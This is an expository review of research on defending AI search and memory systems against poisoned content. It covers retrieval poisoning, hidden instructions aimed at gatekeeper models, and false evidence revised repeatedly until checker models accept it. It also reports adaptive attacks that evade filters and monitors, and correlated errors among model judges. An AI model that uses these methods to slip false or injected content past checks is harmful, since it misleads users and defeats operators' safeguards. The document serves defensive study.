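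The catch rates are also very uncertain because few samples were altered. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 64% for the mixture and as high as 20% for swaps. The team counted an altered document as missed even if the search never retrieved it, which could understate the agent's catch rate. But the agent caught every inserted instruction, so the search probably retrieved nearly all of the altered documents.

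Accuracy was lower in other settings. It fell to 71% when Qwen 3.5 35B wrote the answers, because Qwen's long, hedged answers lowered F and caused more than 20 false alarms. The verdict on a set of documents therefore depends partly on the downstream model's writing style. On claims from FEVER, accuracy was 73%, again lower than for a program that passed everything.

The agent did catch 7 of 12 swaps in one setting, a collection of 40 rules for writing secure software, because a changed identifier or value often conflicted with other rules. However, it also flagged 17 of 68 clean samples and missed every added contradiction and subtle change. Giri and colleagues conclude that better tuning can't fix this weakness, and that catching swapped facts requires knowledge from outside the documents.

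### The same gap in two other systems

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, and Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested quite different defences and found a similar gap.

| | Caught when the text had a visible sign | Caught when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Agent | 15 of 15 (inserted instruction) | 0 of 15 (swapped facts) |
| TriShieldRAG's first layer | 500 of 500 (copied question) | 0 of 500 (same text without the question) |
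| Aegis, a screen for agent memory | 208 of 250 (hidden instruction) | 0 of 360 (plain false statements) |

TriShieldRAG defends a question-answering system with three layers. The first screens each document separately. The second ranks documents by source, relevance and agreement with the other documents. In the third, three models from different companies answer the question and vote. The test used published false documents, five for each of 100 questions, written to support a chosen wrong answer. On the Natural Questions dataset, the system gave the wrong answer 79% of the time without the defence and 1% of the time with it.

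Almost all of that improvement came from one rule in the first layer, which gives any document containing the user's exact question a suspicion score of at least 0.5, the threshold for blocking it. Every attack document began with that question, which helps a document rank highly in a search.

When the team left out the copied question and gave the documents ordinary titles, but kept the false statements unchanged, none of the 500 reached the threshold. On Natural Questions, the system then gave the wrong answer 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85% and 86%. The change made the attack on Natural Questions less effective than before, when it had succeeded 79% of the time, but the three layers added no further protection. The second layer failed even though the researchers had helped it by labelling the false documents as coming from a poisoned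 source.

TriShieldRAG also discards good documents when nobody is attacking. The three models sometimes phrase the same fact differently, which the system can count as disagreement. It then drops the documents it rates least trustworthy. In a test with only clean documents, it discarded a good one on 11 of 100 questions.

Aegis stores notes that an AI agent can look up in later conversations. It comes from Quantify Labs, where Karunanidhi works. Before saving a note, Aegis checks it for malformed input, for passwords and other sensitive data, and for phrases typical of hidden instructions. It can also use a language model to classify the note. Karunanidhi's attack used ordinary sentences, written once and not revised to get past these checks. One user had 20 Spotify playlists, for example, but the planted notes gave the number as 15. False notes made up only 1.2% of the memory, but they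 cut accuracy on 120 questions from 85% to 30%.

The screen is competent at its intended job. Karunanidhi also ran it on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts containing words that are common in attacks. Aegis wrongly flagged 3.5% of them, while two other detectors flagged 42.8%. (The paper's abstract gives 1.5%, but that is the rate without the language model, which Aegis needed for the 208 catches in the table.) On ordinary harmless text, Aegis flagged at most 0.1%. A screen can therefore catch most hidden instructions, rarely flag harmless text, and still pass every false statement.

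Even its success with hidden instructions was partly luck. The rules written to detect them caught none of the 250 in the table. The check for sensitive data caught 155, because those attacks happened to contain text that looked like passwords, and the language model found the rest.

The memory test is an extreme case, because no outsider can know how many playlists someone has. A gatekeeper for web pages can at least draw on its training, and would probably catch a page with the false claim that the *Titanic* sank in the Pacific.

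### Ranking text by where it came from

When the text itself gives nothing away, a system can still consider its origin. Aegis ranks stored notes by a weighted sum that includes similarity to the question and trust in the channel a note came through. The user's own messages get a trust value of 0.7, and text from untrusted sources, such as the web, gets 0. With similarity weight s and trust weight t, and everything else equal, a trusted note stays ahead of an untrusted one only if the untrusted note's advantage in similarity is less than

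0.7 × t / s.

The default weights, t = 0.15 and s = 0.60, make this margin 0.175. The false notes had a larger advantage, 0.32, because they reused the wording of the questions. The default setting therefore barely raised accuracy, which was 31.7% compared with 30% when Karunanidhi switched the trust term off.

Raising t to 0.35 and lowering s to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. But this setting excludes nearly all untrusted text, whether true or false. When there was no attack and the genuine answers came through an untrusted channel, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. Nearly every page on the open web comes through an untrusted channel, so this kind of ranking can't separate true pages from false ones. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of untrusted text in the results instead, but hasn't tested the idea.

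### Detecting tampering and detecting falsehood

Tampering can leave signs in a page, such as an instruction to an AI or a sentence that contradicts the one before it, but a false statement may leave no signs.

Suppose a gatekeeper receives a council notice about a bridge it has no information on. One version gives the weight limit as 7.5 tonnes and another gives 18, and the two are otherwise identical. If the two figures are equally likely to be correct, no rule that uses only the text can have a balanced accuracy above 50% over many such pairs. A more capable model wouldn't change that. The gatekeeper needs information from outside the text, such as its training, other pages, a database or a call to the council.

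Models do much better with such information. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 answered all 100 tasks correctly when it received all the relevant records at once, and 91 when the false document was included. Its main difficulty had been collecting enough evidence before settling on an answer. A general instruction to verify what it found raised accuracy only from 12% to 28%. Telling it to check summaries against the underlying records raised accuracy to between 64% and 67%, but the researchers wrote that instruction for this particular kind of false document.

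Karunanidhi objects that a screen could recognise a false memory only if it already had the correct answer, which would make the memory unnecessary. This is less of a problem for web pages. Checking a stated weight limit is often easier than finding it, because the page gives the gatekeeper a specific figure to look up. But the gatekeeper still repeats part of the downstream model's research.

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that having an agent fact-check a false article cost 3 to 169 times as much as having a language model write one. Some of the articles cited real institutions and government agencies for claims that the agent couldn't verify without consulting experts or seeing unpublished data. Rejecting every claim the agent couldn't verify would stop these articles, but it would also reject true claims like the one about the mason's initials.

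Other search results count as outside evidence only if the same attacker didn't write them. When all five documents given to TriShieldRAG's voting models were false, the models agreed almost completely, and the answer was wrong for 99% of questions.

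## What happens when a page is written to pass the check?

The false notes that got past Aegis, the memory screen, were first drafts. Someone determined to get a false page through can test it on the gatekeeper, or on a similar model, and revise it until the model accepts it. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

A fixed test overstates security against an author who can revise a page until it passes, because it measures only how the gatekeeper does on first drafts. The relevant measure is the share of false claims for which an author can find a passing version within a reasonable number of tries. That share could be close to 100% even if the gatekeeper rejects 99% of first drafts.

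### False evidence before and after revision

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference it makes to revise false evidence. Their test, MISBELIEF, has 4,800 false claims based on real news articles in eight fields, including health, sport and politics. A third are easy to recognise as false, a third mix true and false details, and a third depart only subtly from the original article. Each claim comes with three short pieces of false evidence. GPT-4.1 wrote the claims and the evidence, reviewed the evidence for authenticity, and revised it after each review, up to five times.

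The team then asked seven models, counting Qwen-turbo with and without step-by-step reasoning as two, to rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. Showing the false claims with evidence that had been revised three times raised belief by 93.0% on average, compared with showing the claims alone. GPT-5's belief in the hardest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91.

Percentages are a little misleading on a scale that starts at 1. The easiest claims had the largest percentage rise, about 117%, but average belief in them only went from 1.33 to 2.86, which is still below the midpoint. For a gatekeeper, it is more useful to know how often the model would accept a false claim. Wan and colleagues count any score above 3 as acceptance, which gives these rates for GPT-5:

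| False claims accepted by GPT-5 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.4% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| With unrevised evidence | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| With evidence revised once | 23.4% | 49.1% | 61.2% |
| With evidence revised three times | 37.0% | 64.1% | 74.4% |
| With evidence revised five times | 37.4% | 66.0% | 75.4% |

A fixed test might have ended with the unrevised evidence in the second row. A developer would then have concluded that GPT-5 rejects 99% of even the hardest false claims, and that bad evidence makes it more careful. After three revisions of the evidence, GPT-5 rejected only about 26% of the same claims. Most of the drop came with the first revision, so an author wouldn't need many attempts.

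The author would not need access to the gatekeeper either. All the feedback came from GPT-4.1, yet the revised evidence misled models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Hiding a gatekeeper's scores, or limiting how often someone can submit a page, would give only partial protection, because the author can practise on another model.

More capable models didn't resist better. With evidence revised three times, Llama 3 8B accepted 65% of the hardest claims, fewer than GPT-5. Qwen-turbo accepted 45% without step-by-step reasoning and 71% with it. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely too much on whether the evidence is consistent and too little on what they learned in training. Wan and colleagues also argue that larger models are easier to mislead, but their results support this only weakly. Qwen2.5-72B ended up with higher belief scores than Qwen2.5-32B, but its scores were already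 higher without any evidence, and the evidence raised them less.

The effect also appears with false claims that a model didn't invent. GPT-5 accepted 4.0% of 250 false claims from 16 existing collections of misinformation when it saw each claim alone, and 42.8% when it also saw evidence that had been revised three times.

### How much of the rise is gullibility?

Some of the rise in belief is reasonable. The models were told to judge each claim "based on the provided evidence", and they had no search tool or opposing evidence. Two misinformation experts, also working without looking anything up, gave a sample of the evidence an average credibility score of 3.79 out of 5. A model whose belief never rose with evidence would be useless, since honest reporting wouldn't move it either. MISBELIEF contains no true claims, so it can't show whether honest evidence raises belief more than false evidence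 does.

One published example suggests where a search tool would help. The claim was that a solar eclipse could disrupt mobile phone signals across Latin America for several hours. GPT-4.1's review of the first draft of the evidence called the claim a common misconception. Its review after the third revision noted that it couldn't check the source, but still found that the evidence "appears authentic in its presentation". A gatekeeper with web access could have searched for the source and rejected the evidence if it found nothing, but this rule would also reject genuine pages whose sources aren't online.

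False evidence can also change a model's advice. It changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations in answers to 800 questions from simulated users, in some cases from waiting for confirmation to acting at once. But the team had chosen claims on which the evidence had already changed GPT-5's verdict, so the rate across all claims would probably be lower.

Most of Ghadamyari and Habibi's hidden instructions stopped working after a model rewrote them to pass the gate. But in MISBELIEF, the revisions that satisfied the reviewer also made the evidence more convincing to other models. A gatekeeper that checks only whether a text seems credible is testing for a quality the author already wants the text to have.

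### Warnings about intent

Wan and colleagues propose a defence, Deceptive Intent Shielding, that doesn't depend on proving the evidence false. An analyst model reads the claim and the evidence, explains how the evidence could change people's beliefs, and writes a warning. The downstream model receives the warning before the evidence. The team tried three analysts, each with four downstream models. The average for GPT-5 as analyst is calculated from the published scores.

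| Analyst | Average fall in belief | Hardest false claims accepted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.0% | 59.5% |

The warnings had a much larger effect than the one-word "Low" label in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, perhaps because they give reasons. But even with the best analyst, GPT-5 accepted 35.6% of the hardest claims, compared with 4.7% when it saw no evidence. In this test, removing the evidence would have worked far better than adding warnings to it.

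GPT-4.1's result probably overstates its ability as a gatekeeper, because GPT-4.1 also wrote the evidence. GPT-5's warnings had only about half the effect of GPT-4.1's, even though GPT-5 is the stronger model. Wan and colleagues suggest that a model may be especially good at spotting deceptive patterns like its own. An operator can't count on an attacker using the same model as the gatekeeper.

A more serious problem is that the team never tried the warnings on true claims. The analyst is instructed to issue a warning if the evidence implies that the claim is true, and honest evidence does that too. The council's notice implies that the weight limit on Pellow Bridge is 7.5 tonnes, so an analyst that followed its instructions literally would attach a warning to the notice. To show that models can detect deceptive intent, the team had GPT-5 classify the evidence, and it classified about 99%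 as supporting the claim directly or indirectly. This shows that GPT-5 can recognise support for a claim, but not that it can detect deception.

The fall in belief could therefore just be general distrust. If a warning lowered belief in true and false claims equally, an operator could get the same result by raising the score required to accept a claim, and would wrongly reject just as many true ones. The warnings are useful only if they lower belief in false claims more than belief in true ones.

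The analyst's warnings may well separate true claims from false ones when the analyst knows the subject. One false claim was that an X-ray of a portrait had revealed Bonnie Prince Charlie, the 18th-century claimant to the British throne, to be a woman in disguise. The analyst warned that the claim had no credible historical support and that the evidence was probably fabricated. It was checking facts from memory more than analyzing intent. To find out how often the warnings make this distinction, researchers would need to run the same analyst on true claims with honest evidence.

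### Looking for undue influence

Another defence ignores what a page says and measures how much it shaped the answer. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, a paper first released in 2025, start from the idea that if one false page overrides nine honest ones, the model must have relied on it unusually heavily. This tends to show in the model's attention weights, the same quantities that CrAM adjusts. Their filter adds up the attention that the words of the answer pay to each page, and turns the totals into shares:

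share of a page = 100 × attention to that page / attention to all pages.

If ten pages have equal influence, each has a share of 10 and the variance of the shares is 0. In the main version, the filter removes the page with the largest share if the variance is above 26.2, a threshold based on clean search results. If the other nine pages have equal shares, the variance crosses that threshold once the largest share passes about 25. After each removal, the filter recalculates the shares. It stops when the variance is no longer above the threshold or it has removed as many pages as the operator allows.

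The main tests planted one bad page among ten. The bad page contained either a hidden instruction or false statements. Without a defence, the five models tested gave the attacker's answer 22% to 33% of the time on average, depending on the set of questions, and 88% in the worst case. With the filter, the averages were 7% to 8%. When nobody was attacking, the filter lowered accuracy by about 4% to 6% on average. The filter could remove at most one page, which matched the number planted, but a real operator wouldn't know that number.

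Choudhary and colleagues then attacked their own filter with text optimised to get past it. These adaptive attacks succeeded up to 35% of the time, which the researchers report is still less often than with no defence. Each question took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) of computing, so they tested only 20 per set. With so few questions, a measured rate of 35% is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 57%. The attacker also had full access to the model's internals and to the other pages in its input. Someone posting a false page on the open web would rarely have either, though attacks that need less computing may follow.

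A true page can also have undue influence. The filter relies on most pages being honest, on the honest pages agreeing, and on at least two of them containing the right answer. In the bridge example, only the council's notice gives the current limit, so a model that correctly answered 7.5 tonnes would be relying on that one page, and the filter might well remove it. If most of the pages were false, they would share the influence and none would stand out. Certified Robust RAG, a defence with a mathematical guarantee, can't handle a false majority either.

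Many other defences depend on detecting a side effect of an attack. In their survey from August 2026, Tran and colleagues describe filters that look for documents that disagree with the rest, improbable wording, or unusual activity inside the model. An attacker who adapts to these filters can try to remove each of these signs, but this can be difficult. They note that many published attacks need inside access to the search system or the answering model, so it isn't clear how well they would work on deployed systems. Text optimised to make an attack effective may also read unnaturally.

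The evidence in MISBELIEF avoids both problems, since creating it required no inside access and experts found it fairly credible. It could also succeed more easily than a planted page usually can, because it did not compete with true pages.

Defenders can also adapt. Tran and colleagues describe methods that trace a wrong answer to the document responsible for it, so an operator can block the document and add it to future tests. So far, these methods mostly explain failures after they happen.

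### Instructions aimed at the gatekeeper

A gatekeeper has to read a page to judge it, so any instructions hidden in the page reach the gatekeeper first. If the gatekeeper is a language model, those instructions may redirect it, just as they might redirect the downstream model. Giving the gatekeeper no tools limits the damage, because it then can't send emails or delete files. But it can still certify a false page as factual, which may be all that the person who wrote the page wanted.

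Developers now publish figures on how well their models resist hidden instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to malicious instructions in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI also used this approach to train the model, so the model may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker. On a separate benchmark of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

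Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a figure of 1.0% on a nearly identical version of that benchmark. It also warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", and reports a second test in which an adaptive attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

| | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Adaptive attacker: successful attempts | Adaptive attacker: scenarios with any success |
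|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 looks almost five times as safe as Opus 5 on the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. The tests also differ in other ways, as the fixed one includes tasks outside coding and the adaptive attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios with earlier Claude models. Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive. Even so, anyone choosing between the models on the fixed results alone would have picked the one that did worse against this attacker.

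Attackers are also much more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. According to VentureBeat, when the older Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic also runs a kind of gatekeeper, a set of probes that inspect the results of web searches and other tools before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like a hidden instruction. With the probes on, the adaptive attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2.05% of attempts, down from 9.26%, but it still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

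None of these figures measures how well a model checks facts. The Gray Swan benchmark counts an attack as successful if the model takes a harmful action, such as stealing data, destroying files or making an unauthorised payment. An attack on a gatekeeper only has to make it output "pass", which is also its normal response to an accurate page. Training a model to refuse suspicious payments may not help it notice that a page has influenced its verdict.

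A false page also needn't contain instructions, as the notes in the Aegis test showed. It might instead falsely claim to be independently verified. The gatekeeper would have to check that claim too, and even perfect resistance to instructions wouldn't help it do so.

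## Do the two models make the same mistakes?

If the downstream model trusts every claim the gatekeeper passes, the system's false acceptance rate equals the gatekeeper's. If the downstream model also judges each claim itself, a false claim gets through only when both models accept it. This false agreement happens more often when the two models tend to be wrong about the same claims.

Real systems probably fall between these cases. When Yang and colleagues put a false value in search results, with no gatekeeper involved, models used it in 68% of their answers. A downstream model that behaves this way judges what it reads, but not very strictly.

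### Combining two error rates

Let p₁ be the gatekeeper's false acceptance rate and p₂ the downstream model's, both measured on the same false claims. For each claim, let E₁ be 1 if the gatekeeper accepts it and 0 if not, and define E₂ in the same way for the downstream model. The false agreement rate, FA, is the average of E₁ × E₂, because that product is 1 only when both models accept the claim. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − p₁p₂. The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by both standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

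FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Independent errors would produce a rate of p₁p₂, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlation. Here are the results for 1,000 false claims when the gatekeeper accepts 10% of them and the downstream model would accept 5%:

| Error correlation | Both accept | Share of the gatekeeper's 100 misses that the downstream model also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (0.5%) | 5% |
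| 0.25 | 21 (2.1%) | 21% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 (5%) | 50% |

The maximum is 50 because the downstream model accepts only 50 claims in total. With a correlation of just 0.25, a downstream model that rejects 95% of all false claims rejects only 79% of those that get past the gatekeeper. Testing each model separately wouldn't reveal this drop.

Correlation matters less if the downstream model accepts most false claims. If it accepted 68% of them, the false agreement rate would be 6.8% with independent errors and at most 10% with positively correlated ones. The downstream model would then catch at most about a third of the gatekeeper's misses, unless the errors were negatively correlated.

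Two similar models, whose errors are correlated, let more false claims through than two models with independent errors, but they also block fewer true claims. If both models must accept a claim, a true claim is lost whenever either model rejects it. If each model wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, the system loses 19% of them when the errors are independent and 14.5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

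### Does a different model family help?

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured false agreement between pairs of models. It used 15 open-weight models from five families (lines of related models from one developer, such as Llama or Qwen), with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, ranging from one-line facts about cities to film reviews paired with a statement about the reviewer's opinion. This gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

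The team obtained each model's verdicts in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and measured the probability that it answered "Yes". They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They used two types of probe, mass-mean and logistic, which differ in how they learn the boundary between true and false.

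The models' own answers had a false agreement rate of 30.2%, partly because many of the models lean towards "Yes". After the team adjusted the answers to accept claims as often as the mass-mean probes did, the rate was 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. Nearly all of the remaining difference came from the probes' greater accuracy. Independent errors would produce 9.3% false agreement for the adjusted answers and 5.4% for the probes, while correlation added 4.0% and 3.7% respectively.

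Using models from different families made little difference:

| | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both types of probe, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family, but false agreement was lower with only one type. The comparison is slightly biased against pairs from different families, because two of the five families contained a single, relatively inaccurate model that could only be paired with models from other families. Without those two models, false agreement for mass-mean probes was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. For logistic probes, it was 8.4% in both cases.

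Mixing model families helped by about one percentage point at best, while individual combinations ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An operator would learn much more by testing the pair itself than by checking who made the models. On average, the less accurate probe in a pair disagreed with only about 40% of the other's errors and repeated the rest.

### Finding shared errors without knowing the answers

To measure false agreement directly, an operator needs claims already known to be false. For a page published this morning, nobody may have checked them yet. Gorbett and colleagues get around part of this problem with pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as:

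- Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two.
- Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two.

The models judge each claim separately. If both models accept both claims in a pair, they have both accepted a falsehood, and an operator can count these cases without knowing which claim is false. The false agreement rate is at least the share of pairs where this happens.

The check can't detect a mistake if the models' verdicts on the two claims are consistent, as when both wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller". In the team's illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The check detects only those six mistakes.

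In the experiments, the share of false agreements the check found varied widely by dataset, from 30% to 78% for the models' adjusted answers and from 5% to 77% for the probes. Training a model to be more consistent can make the check less effective, because the model's remaining errors involve fewer contradictions.

A model that has been misled by a web page will often be consistently wrong. After reading the library's page about Pellow Bridge, it may accept the claim that the weight limit is 18 tonnes and reject the claim that it is any other figure. The check is probably better at finding claims that confuse both models than false claims that both believe. It also depends on the claims in each pair being proper complements. If both claims are true, the check will record a shared error when two models correctly accept them.

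Gorbett and colleagues also ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how confident the less confident probe was. About 23% of the claims in the lowest tenth were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. Ranking claims this way could help an operator decide which ones to send to a person for review, but it requires access to the models' internals.

### More accurate models share more of their mistakes

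Two large studies from 2025 found that errors become more alike as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger set and 60% in the smaller one. Random choices would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

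Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 points in the larger set, but by only 2.2 in the smaller one. Accuracy had a much bigger effect than sharing a developer in the smaller set, where the team's regression predicts about 13.5 points more agreement when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. They subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and the remaining agreement still rose with accuracy.

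They also found that models grade other models more leniently when those models make mistakes similar to their own. Qwen2.5-72B, grading without an answer key, marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A gatekeeper might be similarly lenient towards web pages written by a model like itself, but they didn't test this.

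Recent models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In a wider group of six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

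High accuracy doesn't fully explain the correlation between the models' errors. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, GPT, Claude and Grok averaged only 71% accuracy, yet their error correlation was 0.60.

### Nine judges, about two votes

An operator might try to solve the problem by adding gatekeepers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one short text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking whether a document supports a claim. One hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the most common label counted as correct.

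The average error correlation was 0.39. For n judges, the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so nine judges carried about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so judges with the same correlation could never be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes.

All nine panel members were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On a second set of items, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member scored 84.2%.

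Changing how the votes were counted didn't help much. The established methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and simulated panels. Hossain and colleagues used eight datasets from LLM-AggreFact to test two methods that allow for shared errors, and neither was more accurate than a simple majority vote.

A panel's effective number of votes measures how much independent information it has, but doesn't directly predict its accuracy. In Scarinci, Negri and colleagues' *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) checked whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as its colour. The judges amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet their majority was more accurate than any one of them. An expert reviewed 100 of their unanimous verdicts and overturned none. The team had accepted most labels because the panel agreed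 with them, which inflates the overall accuracy but doesn't affect the expert's review.

The difference may lie in the task, since there is little to dispute when a product title includes "Silver Finish". Using different models also helped a little, as three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, against 89.9% for one model with three prompts. GauntletScore is closer to Kohli's result, because its several readers did barely better than the best one alone.

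Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often many models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations would predict. On those 17 problems, no method of voting among the models' answers could select a correct one.

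### How far these results apply to web pages

None of these correlations comes from a gatekeeper and a downstream model reading live web pages. The highest comes from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

| | Task | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging fixed claims true or false | 0.25 (adjusted answers), 0.28 (mass-mean probes) |
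| Scarinci and colleagues | Checking product attributes | 0.36 |
| Kohli | Deciding whether one text follows from another | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.56 (three leading models) |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting events | 0.77 |

Some of the measured correlation could be due to bad labels, because two models that correctly judge a mislabeled item both count as wrong. This is a concern for Kohli's items, many of which people disagreed about, but bad labels are unlikely to explain most of the correlation. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, probe errors were more correlated on simple facts with almost no bad labels (0.36) than on the dataset with the noisiest labels (0.19). When Hossain and colleagues deliberately reversed up to 10% of their labels, the average correlation in their panel of small open models rose only from 0.208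 to 0.226.

### Why errors coincide

Shared training data is a plausible cause of the correlation, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. If several history sites copied the wrong date for Pellow Bridge from one newspaper, two unrelated models could both have learned it. But none of these studies varied the models' training data, so they can't show how much of the correlation it causes.

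Two models may also share a developer or a design. Using a regression, Kim and colleagues found that both were associated with shared mistakes. But almost all pairs of models, including pairs from different companies, agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

Models may also make the same mistakes because some claims are harder than others. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, and this explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well small open models did, and controlling for it barely changed the correlation between leading models on one dataset. However, a claim that is easy for people or small models could still be hard for every leading model, so these results may understate the effect of difficulty.

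On the web, two models can also make the same mistakes because they read the same page. This effect can be strong. Suppose there are 1,000 false claims, 900 on ordinary pages and 100 on very convincing ones. Each model accepts 5% of the claims on ordinary pages and 80% of those on convincing pages, and the models' errors are independent within each type of page.

Each model then accepts 125 of the 1,000 claims. The two models accept about 66 of the same claims, compared with about 16 if their errors were independent overall. This corresponds to an error correlation of 0.46. The pages alone create this correlation, so it can occur even if the models share no training data.

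If all 1,000 claims were on convincing pages, the correlation would be zero, but both models would still accept the same 640 claims. Two models that are easy to fool can therefore share many mistakes even when the correlation is low. An attacker can cause this by making pages more convincing, as GPT-4.1 did with the false evidence in MISBELIEF.

### A better gatekeeper or a different one?

If the downstream model trusts everything the gatekeeper passes, only the gatekeeper's accuracy matters, so switching to a different model family helps only if the new gatekeeper makes fewer mistakes. If the downstream model also judges the content itself, the formula allows a comparison. In this example, each model starts with a false acceptance rate of 20%, and their error correlation is 0.36.

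| Change | False agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| Correlation falls to 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Gatekeeper's false acceptance rate falls to 10% | 6.3% |
| Gatekeeper's rate falls to 10%, but correlation rises to 0.56 | 8.7% |

Halving the gatekeeper's error rate helps more than lowering the correlation between the two models' errors by the amount Gorbett and colleagues found between model families. But much of that gain disappears if the better gatekeeper's errors are also more correlated with the downstream model's.

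A much weaker gatekeeper's errors would be less correlated with those of the model it protects. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the error correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. The leading models were wrong on 11% of items on average, and the small ones on 34%. At those rates, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5% of items, compared with 4.8% for a leading model and a small one. But the mixed pair would disagree on about 35% of items, compared with 11% for two leading models. The operator would have to resolve all those disagreements, which is a lot of extra work for such a small improvement.

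It may be better to choose models by how differently they behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. Tieman and Markou measured how well pairs of answers compressed together, since two texts with shared patterns take up less space when compressed as one. They then removed the effects of length and character frequency.

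Models whose answers had less in common by this measure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks, though the link was modest. Panels of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels. An operator could use this method without labelled claims, but it has not been tested on fact-checking.

### Giving the gatekeeper different evidence

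A different model that reads the same false page may well be fooled too. The gatekeeper could instead check the page's claims against something the downstream model hasn't read.

*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested Mistral 7B on 60 questions about company filings, after changing one figure in each source passage to a plausible wrong one. The model answered each question five times, and its most common answer was never right. Its five answers agreed about as often as they had with the genuine passages, so the level of agreement did not show that a passage had been altered.

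The team compared two ways of checking the answer. They looked for its figure in the altered passage that the model had read and, separately, in the original passage.

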